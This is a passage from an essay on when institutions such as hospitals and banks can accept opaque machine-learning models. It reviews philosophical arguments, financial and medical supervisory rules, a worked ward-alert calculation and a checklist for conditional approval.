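Another argument for reliance is that people can't explain their own decisions accurately either. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and the experimenter secretly handed them the other picture. Most didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Some philosophers, including Zerilli and Buckner, conclude from such findings that human decisions are as opaque as a network's. A hospital therefore applies a double standard if it demands a full account from a model but accepts a doctor's reasons, which the doctor may have invented afterwards.

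Blackman and Veerapen find a similar double standard in the debate about informed consent. Doctors treat "idiopathic" illnesses, whose cause nobody knows, and diagnose some diseases only by ruling out others. In the literature they reviewed, nobody suggests that patients cannot consent to treatment in these cases.

Peters replies that an invented reason can become a real one, because giving a reason changes how people behave afterwards. When researchers showed the same pairs of faces again, people who had been tricked kept choosing the face they had defended. In another experiment, researchers misled people about their own answers to a political question. The resulting change of opinion lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it. Other people also hold us to our reasons. A manager who rejects an applicant for lack of experience can expect complaints if she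 then hires someone with less.

A separate explanation program doesn't affect the decisions of the model it explains. If the program cites age when the model uses ethnicity, the program will keep making that mistake until someone corrects it. A language model that writes out its working before answering is a partial exception, because the working can affect the answer. But nothing commits the model to the same reasons for the next applicant.

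The experiments support only part of Peters's reply. They measured whether people stuck to a choice, not whether they gave the stated reason more weight in new cases. To support the claim about new cases, Peters relies on the observation that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, which may only mean that inconsistency is hard to notice. Peters knows of no study that compares how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions, and claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. Any improvement also comes too late to help the first applicant, who may have received a false reason for a prejudiced refusal.

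An institution can make commitments about how it will decide future cases, even if its model cannot. For example, the lender's promise in the recourse letter to keep applying the same model and cutoff gives applicants some of the predictability that Peters values in human reasons.

### Whether reliability carries over to this case

Grote sees opacity in medicine as a problem because it threatens two goals: ensuring that a model works beyond the setting where it was tested, and helping clinicians make good decisions with models. Grote considers interpretability by design more promising than post-hoc explanation or reliabilism.

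Durán acknowledges that a model may be reliable in some places but not others. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgment. A hospital in Copenhagen could not have relied on the American results, although the mismatch doesn't show whether Watson or the doctors were right in each case.

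A model can also become unreliable without anyone noticing. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. The factory closes, and five years later the model still overestimates their risk. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have become dangerous, and afterwards nobody can tell that the operations were unnecessary. Véliz and colleagues think only a randomised trial would reveal the mistake.

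Blackman and Veerapen regard poor generalisation as a fault of the algorithm and its training data, which people can find by examining how developers built the model. They correctly note that an explainable model can have the same fault. However, someone who could read the model would have a chance to notice the postcode in it and ask why it was there.

Even a well-tested model may be unreliable for a particular patient. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of patients overall, and for all 30 test patients who share this patient's age group and other illnesses. The true error rate for such patients could still be nearly 10%. There may be no test cases for rarer combinations of age and illness, and no test can measure the effect of a fact nobody recorded.

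### Advice that cannot be combined with other knowledge

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, defend transparency for the doctor's sake instead of the patient's. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while a model recommends another. If the doctor can see that the recommendation rests partly on the patient's ethnicity, she can look into it and may either learn of a genetic risk she had overlooked and change her mind, or find that the model is mistaken. With an opaque model, she can only defer without knowing why she was wrong, or trust her own judgment over a model that is right more often.

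A doctor who doesn't know what a warning is based on may also misjudge how much it adds to what she already knows. Suppose a model warns of kidney failure in a patient who takes trimethoprim, an antibiotic that can raise blood creatinine without harming the kidneys. The doctor should discount the warning if it is based on creatinine and act if it is based on a fall in urine output, but she can't tell which from the model's overall accuracy.

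A doctor who suspects that a model's warning depends on an unusual creatinine reading may not need to understand the whole model to find out. She could enter the patient's usual creatinine level and run the model again. If the warning disappears, it depended on the creatinine reading. This works when the doctor already has a suspicion, but it won't alert her to a risk she has never considered.

Explanations can help researchers develop new clinical tools. Lim and colleagues mention a study of patients in cardiac arrest in which a model's use of creatinine led researchers to develop a new score for deciding whom to put on a machine that does the work of the heart and lungs. Comparing accuracy on today's patients would miss such a benefit. However, a link the model has found may not be causal.

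Lim and colleagues argue that transparency is a reason to prefer a model, but that greater accuracy may outweigh it. They consider transparency less valuable in an emergency, when nobody has time to study the reasons, and they count a post-hoc explanation as transparent only if it represents the model closely. They expect doctors who see a model's reasons to rely on it more appropriately, but experiments on explanations have mostly found small or mixed effects.

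Blackman and Veerapen reply that if the doctor has other knowledge, she can use the model alongside it without an explanation, and if she has none, she could not assess an explanation anyway. In the first case they concede much of the point, since they accept that an explanation might help her combine the model's advice with what she knows.

### Reasons owed to other people

If a patient asks why she needs surgery, "the model is right 90% of the time" gives her a reason to believe the recommendation but no information about her own case. Some critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen think that a doctor who can explain an upsetting diagnosis respects the patient's dignity and makes denial less likely. Defenders of opaque models answer that informed consent has always required information about risks and benefits, not mechanisms. Medicine leaflets, for example, list side effects but seldom help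 anyone understand how the drug works.

This answer works better for a patient who is free to refuse treatment than for a rejected borrower, who may need reasons to dispute the decision. Some laws require such reasons, but the borrower would still have a moral claim to them if the laws changed.

Véliz and colleagues also worry that a model can hide value judgments. A recommendation of chemotherapy may put a longer life ahead of freedom from pain, and a patient with other priorities couldn't tell. Durán and Jongsma would have the system rank several treatments, with their risks and side effects, so that the patient can choose. The builders know what they trained the model to predict, which makes part of the problem easier to solve. If the target was survival for five years, the hospital can tell the patient. But if they trained the model to imitate past doctors' choices, nobody may know which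 values its recommendations reflect.

### Comparisons with scanners and drugs

Doctors who defend opaque models often compare them to other tools they don't fully understand:

| | What people know about how it works | What stays constant | What tests usually measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI scanner | Physicists and engineers understand how it produces an image | The physics, with regular calibration | Whether images match objects of known structure |
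| Lithium | Its mechanism is uncertain | The substance | Patients' health in randomised trials |
| Learned model | Engineers know the arithmetic but often not why it gives a particular output | The model, if nobody updates it | Often only agreement with past records |

The scanner is opaque to most doctors, but an engineer can predict that a metal implant will distort the image, and roughly where. Nobody can reliably predict in this way how a large network will respond to an unusual patient. Durán's own comparison with a microscope has the same weakness, since the optical laws behind the microscope are part of what makes it reliable.

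Durán and Jongsma use the MRI scanner to argue more narrowly that doctors can be responsible for tools they don't fully understand, as long as they know enough to stay in control. The comparison supports that claim, but it doesn't show whether anyone has to understand the tool.

Lithium is a closer match because even experts are uncertain how it works. Véliz and colleagues object that a drug's mechanism stays the same, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. A hospital can meet this objection by not updating the model, but its patients, equipment and record-keeping can still change. A critic in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a model for diabetic eye disease that did better than experts during development but could not grade many images in a Thai hospital because the lighting was poor. A readable model would have needed good lighting too, so the example supports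 local testing more than it supports explanations.

Another critic argues that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows what went into her decision, and would hesitate if the trials had included few patients like hers. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can compare her patient with the people in a model's training data in the same way. She can make that comparison if the developer publishes who those people were.

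Opaque models differ from drugs like lithium most in the evidence behind them. Doctors trust lithium because trials compared patients who took it with patients who did not. Few hospitals have such evidence for the models they use, and high accuracy on old records is a poor substitute. The comparison with drugs therefore justifies relying on an opaque model that has passed similar trials, but gives little support for relying on one that hasn't.

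### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Evidence can partly settle whether a model is reliable in a given case. Local trials and separate error rates for each patient group would answer many of Grote's worries about generalisation, and a failed trial would refute the claim that the model is reliable. Some uncertainty will remain about rare kinds of patients and future conditions, and people who agree on the results may still disagree about how much uncertainty a patient should bear.

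Whether users can detect a model's errors without an explanation varies by task and has to be tested. In Lebovitz's study, for example, the lung radiologists could check an unexplained result, but the bone-age group could not. Defenders of reliance need this evidence as much as critics do, because if they count on a doctor to catch the model's mistakes and she cannot, the model is in practice making the decision alone.

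No experiment can settle whether people are owed reasons for a decision regardless of its accuracy. Suppose two lenders refuse exactly the same applicants and make the same mistakes, but only one gives true reasons. Someone who thinks the other lender's applicants have a complaint values reasons for their own sake, or as a matter of respect. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that the public trusts accurate systems more than understandable ones, which is useful to a hospital that wants patients to accept its model. But even if everyone in such a study preferred accuracy, a refused applicant could still be entitled to know why.

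## Criteria for deciding whether the remaining opacity is acceptable

Whoever approves a model has to decide whether its remaining opacity is acceptable in a particular setting, whatever their view of opaque models in general. Practitioners and supervisors mostly weigh the same criteria: how severe an error would be and whether anyone could undo it, who is entitled to reasons for a decision, how much better the model performs than a simpler one, whether users can check its advice in time, how stable the setting is, and whether the institution can stop using the model.

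These considerations often conflict. A model that files invoices can make mistakes every day without much harm, because a clerk can refile one in a minute. A model that advises which patients can leave intensive care may be wrong far less often, but some of its errors cannot be undone.

### How practitioners have decided

For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people in five countries, mostly public servants and contractors, about machine-learning projects in government. Modellers at tax agencies had the skills to build neural networks that detect fraudulent returns, but they often chose simpler models because colleagues were more willing to use a system whose logic they had seen. One agency's lead analyst also found transparency useful when the agency had to explain a decision to a taxpayer or defend it before a tribunal.

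Before building a model to score gang members' risk of knife crime, a contractor agreed with a city's police on a target accuracy of about 75%. The contractor then cut the number of inputs from 18,000 to 200, then 20, then 8. Because the target was already set, nobody had to add complexity once the model met it. But the model was a random forest, so the police could know which eight inputs it used and still be unable to follow how hundreds of trees combined them.

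Some institutions wanted opacity. The tax agency that valued explanations for taxpayers did not show its auditors each business's risk indicators, because it feared the auditors would base their investigations on the indicators instead of the model's actual output.

The interviews date from late 2016, and Veale did not aim for a representative sample. They show which considerations influenced real projects, but not how common each was.

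Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Bank of England's 2024 survey, in which half of the financial firms reported only a partial understanding of their AI technologies because they used other companies' models. The survey covers every kind of use, so it doesn't show that half of firms make important decisions with models they only partly understand. But it suggests that much of the opacity comes from suppliers who withhold information. A bank can reduce this opacity by demanding documents and test access before it signs a contract.

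Financial firms seem cautious about using AI in decisions that affect customers, and use it mostly for internal work. One exception is Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank that has used machine learning to calculate how much capital it must hold against credit losses.

### A proposal for waivers

In their paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues start from a difficulty in the rules on model risk, the risk of losses from a faulty or misused model. Few of these rules mention explainability, but many implicitly require it. For example, a validator can't judge whether a model is conceptually sound without knowing something about how it works. The rules also require the strictest checks for the riskiest models, and opacity can raise a model's risk rating, so the models that are hardest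 to explain face the strongest demands for explanation.

The researchers treat explainability as a matter of degree. A supervisor may conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent", and whether that is enough depends on the use. The researchers suggest that firms set a standard of explainability for each use, and that developers justify choosing a complex model over a simple one, which they could do by comparing the two in scenarios with substantially different inputs.

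Their more controversial suggestion is a waiver for some models that fall short of the standard. The shortfall must be limited, and the model must perform "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The supervisor would also consider how risky the use is and require safeguards. These could include frequent tests of the stability of the model's results, some run by outsiders, along with monitoring, tighter data controls, human oversight and a circuit breaker that automatically halts the model in extreme conditions. Where errors could seriously harm customers or the bank itself, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a relevant fault.

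For models that calculate a bank's required capital, the researchers suggest a compromise in which supervisors could allow complex models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a stricter output floor, which limits how far a model can reduce the requirement. If the standard method requires €100 million and the bank's model only €60 million, a floor of 80% means the bank must hold €80 million. The floor limits the damage when the model underestimates the requirement, even if nobody can explain why it did.

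The paper does not define a limited shortfall or a significant improvement. An institution could define the shortfall as the unanswered questions on its original list, along with the harm that could follow from each. Counting the questions would not be enough, because a lender might answer nine out of ten and still not know how its network would behave in a recession, which could matter more than the other nine together.

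The waiver also relies heavily on evidence that the opaque model performs better. Tests provide this evidence only for the conditions they cover, but opacity is most dangerous when conditions change in untested ways. A fair comparison therefore has to include the periods when the opaque model is faulty and nobody has noticed.

### What supervisors already allow

The waiver is only a proposal by the four researchers. Existing documents differ in strictness and legal force. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) sets minimum requirements in its Model Management Standards, which include its *Model Governance* rules. Canada's financial supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), issued *Guideline E-23* (2025) for banks and insurers. Three US agencies jointly issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The International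 Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS, 2025) has published an application paper on AI. According to its *Draft Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2024), such papers contain advice and examples but no new requirements.

| Issuer | Force | If a firm cannot fully explain a model |
|---|---|---|
| CBUAE | Minimum requirements | The firm must not treat a methodology from a third party as fit for purpose unless it fully understands it |
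| OSFI | Guideline, effective 1 May 2027 | The firm may approve the model if it has compensating measures or a justification |
| Federal Reserve | Guidance since 17 April 2026, not enforceable | The bank may compare the model with others if its theory is impractical to evaluate |
| IAIS | Advice to supervisors | The insurer may compensate with measures such as human oversight, or consider a simpler model |

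A strict reading of the UAE rule would exclude any language model that a bank rents, because the bank doesn't know how the supplier trained it. But the rule refers to a "methodology", and a bank may fully understand how a supplier selects inputs, trains boosted trees and tests them without being able to explain each score. On this reading, the rule forbids reliance on secret methods but permits some complexity. Other provisions support a stricter reading. A bank that lacks the skills to manage a complex model should simplify or replace it, and the CBUAE's *General Standards* require a check before launch that the bank can explain the model's results.

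The UAE standards still appear to be in force. The CBUAE issued separate guidance on AI in February 2026, which Pinsent Masons' *UAE Central Bank publishes responsible AI guidance for financial sector* describes as non-binding. Plenitude Consulting's *CBUAE Issues New AI and ML Guidance for Financial Institutions* (2026) reports that the central bank expects firms to align their AI governance with the older standards.

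OSFI is more permissive than the proposed waiver in one respect. It allows a firm to approve a model with known weaknesses if the firm has compensating measures or if the people responsible justify using it. A firm that relies on justification alone accepts the model's opacity without doing anything to limit the harm.

The American agencies ask for the least. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about these technologies. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists, among the documents the agencies withdrew, the examiners' handbook that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite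 for the principle that banks should check whether a model's explainability suits its use.

Comparing a model with others, as the American guidance allows, is useful but can miss errors the models share. Two models trained on the same hospital records could both wrongly learn that asthma protects people from pneumonia, and their agreement would reassure a validator.

The IAIS acknowledges that systems for images, text or video may be hard to explain, and suggests considering all of an insurer's safeguards together. It also suggests using simpler models, or using complex models only to challenge and fine-tune traditional ones. For instance, the lender could keep its point score for decisions and use the network to find groups of applicants for whom the score predicts risk poorly.

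### Advice that someone can check in time

When deciding whether to regulate software as a medical device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers whether clinicians can check the software's advice. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software for health professionals falls outside the definition of a device if it meets four criteria set by law. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a professional's judgment without replacing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

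To meet this last criterion, the FDA recommends that suppliers list the inputs and describe in plain language how they developed and tested the software, and on which patients. The software should also flag missing or unexpected data about the patient. One of the FDA's examples, a program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, fails the criterion. Its supplier trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites but doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the details of the validation data or the variables that most influenced a recommendation.

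A neural network could perhaps pass if its supplier provided all this information, but it would still be opaque because nobody could follow its calculations. The list of influential variables could also be wrong.

Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion however simple it is, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. One of the FDA's examples is an alert that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to detect that a patient is deteriorating, and even a point score that did this would be a device. According to the National Law Review, the FDA has removed most of the wording under which urgent software automatically failed another criterion, but it still considers time pressure under this one.

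If software fails the test, the FDA can apply its rules for medical devices, which may require a review before sale, but the software is not banned. Hospitals elsewhere can use the same reasoning. If nurses cannot check an alert in the time available, the hospital needs stronger evidence that the alert is right.

### The ward calculation

Suppose 300 patients a year deteriorate seriously on a hospital ward. A readable model would warn staff in time about 240 of them and an opaque model about 255, with equal numbers of false alarms. But the hospital sometimes changes how it records data, such as oxygen levels. If such a change went unnoticed for a year, the opaque model would warn staff in time about only 180 patients. Assume for now that staff would spot and correct the same problem in the readable model at once.

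Let p be the chance of such a change in a given year. If the fault lasts all year, the opaque model finds 255 − 75p patients on average. It is better than the readable model only if

255 − 75p > 240, so p < 15 / 75 = 20%

If monitoring leads to a repair after three months, each change costs 75 × 3/12 = 18.75 patients instead of 75. The limit rises to 15 / 18.75 = 80%. In general,

limit = yearly gain / patients lost per change

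The ward has recorded two such changes in the past five years, or 0.4 a year. At that rate, the opaque model is better with monitoring and worse without it. However, two events are weak evidence, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.44 a year.

The gain is uncertain too. Suppose that in the test year the opaque model alone found 25 patients and the readable model alone found 10. The difference is 15, but its 95% range is about 4 to 26. The table shows how the limit changes with this and other assumptions:

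| Assumptions | Found by the opaque model in a year with one change | Opaque model is better while the yearly rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| The fault lasts all year | 180 | 20% |
| Repair takes three months | 236 | 80% |
| Repair takes three months, and the true gain is only 4 | 228 | 25% |
| Repair takes three months, and the same change cuts the readable model to a rate of 180 a year for one month | 236 (readable model: 235) | 109% |
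| Staff notice after one month and use the readable model during two months of repairs | 246 | 171% |

Switching to the readable model helps most. With this fallback, the opaque model is better even in a year with one change. With the most pessimistic figures, a gain of 4 and a rate of 144%, the opaque model finds about 5 fewer patients a year than the readable one. With the ward's best estimates, it finds 11 or 12 more. The ward still has to judge whether that benefit is worth the risk, but it has limited the loss to a few patients, compared with 60 if a fault lasted all year.

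This depends on noticing the fault within about a month. Roughly 25 patients deteriorate each month, and the opaque model normally misses about 4 of them. After a data change, it would miss about 10. If the ward stops the model whenever it misses 8 or more out of 25, it has about an 85% chance of catching the fault in the first month. This rule will also stop a model that is working normally about once every three years, and it requires staff to record every deterioration that came without a warning. The ward can also compare the two models' alerts daily, because a sudden rise in disagreements could reveal the fault sooner.

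This example assumes that staff would notice faults in a readable model at once, which is optimistic. A readable model protects patients only if somebody competent reads it, and outsiders had to judge the original Epic sepsis model mainly by its results. If both models' faults took equally long to find, the readable model would lose most of its advantage in this example.

The calculation also gives every missed patient equal weight. If a data change hid nearly all the warnings for one group, such as patients with chronic lung disease, the ward might reasonably reject the opaque model even if it found more patients overall.

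### An order for the decision

An institution can work through the considerations in the following order. The early steps need little new data and can make the later ones unnecessary.

1. List the questions that remain unanswered and who needs the answers. Refuse the model if it cannot provide reasons that the law requires or that the institution has promised.
2. Describe the worst plausible error, how many people it could affect before anyone notices, and whether anyone can put it right. A lender can reverse a mistaken refusal, but a hospital may be unable to reverse the harm from a missed deterioration. If errors could be grave and permanent, require a trial in the actual setting, not just accuracy on old records.
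3. Measure the gain over the best readable model. Use the readable model if the gain may be smaller than the minimum set before the test.
4. Give users some wrong advice in a test, with no more time than they have at work. If they rarely catch it, don't count their review as a safeguard.
5. Estimate how often the setting changes and how long a fault would last, then repeat the ward calculation with pessimistic figures. Refuse the model if the possible loss is more than the institution is prepared to accept.
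6. Switch the model off for a day and work with the fallback. Refuse the model if staff cannot manage without it.

The sixth step is worth doing, even if it seems excessive. If staff cannot work without the model, it is much easier to find that out before a fault than during one.

A model that passes every step should get only conditional approval, because some questions about it remain unanswered. The conditions should state which cases the model may handle, what results would require stopping it, who will stop it and when the approval expires. An expiry date means that someone has to argue for keeping the model, which might otherwise stay in use until someone argued against it.

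OSFI's triggers for reviewing a model are a good starting point. They include a change to the model, a breach of a performance threshold, a significant change in the data and a scheduled date. OSFI also lists excessive overrides by users as a possible reason to retire a model. The institution should also review an opaque model when a new readable model performs about as well, because the original reason for accepting the opacity would then be gone.

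The people who built or bought the model shouldn't decide alone whether its remaining opacity is acceptable. The Central Bank of the UAE requires a model oversight committee with most members from outside the business lines. A small clinic may have to ask a hospital for an independent reviewer. For a model that files invoices, one manager can go through the steps in an afternoon.

### A one-page record

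OSFI requires firms to record each significant model's owner, reviewer, approver, approved uses, limitations and next review date, among other things. The ward's record adds what remains unexplained and why the ward accepted it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Deterioration alert, neural network, version 2.1 |
| Decision | Approved with conditions on 7 December 2026; expires on 7 June 2027 |
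| Approved use | Adult patients on this ward. A nurse examines the patient after every alert. Routine checks continue as before |
| Unanswered questions | Nurses: why did the alert sound for this patient? Validator: which changes in record-keeping would disable the model? |
| Outcome | Opacity managed for both questions, resolved for neither |
| Worst plausible error | After an unnoticed data change, 40% of deteriorations come without a warning, and some patients die |
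| Gain over the readable model | 15 more patients a year out of 300, with a range of 4 to 26. Minimum set before the test: 3 |
| Data changes | Two in five years. Estimated net effect: 11 or 12 more patients found a year; on pessimistic figures, 5 fewer |
| Evidence from users | In a timed test, nurses caught 4 of 20 false reassurances, so the ward does not count their review as a safeguard against missed alerts |
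| Stop | 8 or more misses in any month's 25 deteriorations. The ward manager switches the model off without asking for permission |
| Fallback | The readable model, which runs in the background. Staff used it alone for a day on 24 November |
| Early review | Any change to the model, the monitors or the record software; a stop; a readable model within 3 patients a year |
| Disagreement | The validator would have preferred six more months of silent testing, because the gain may be as small as 4 |
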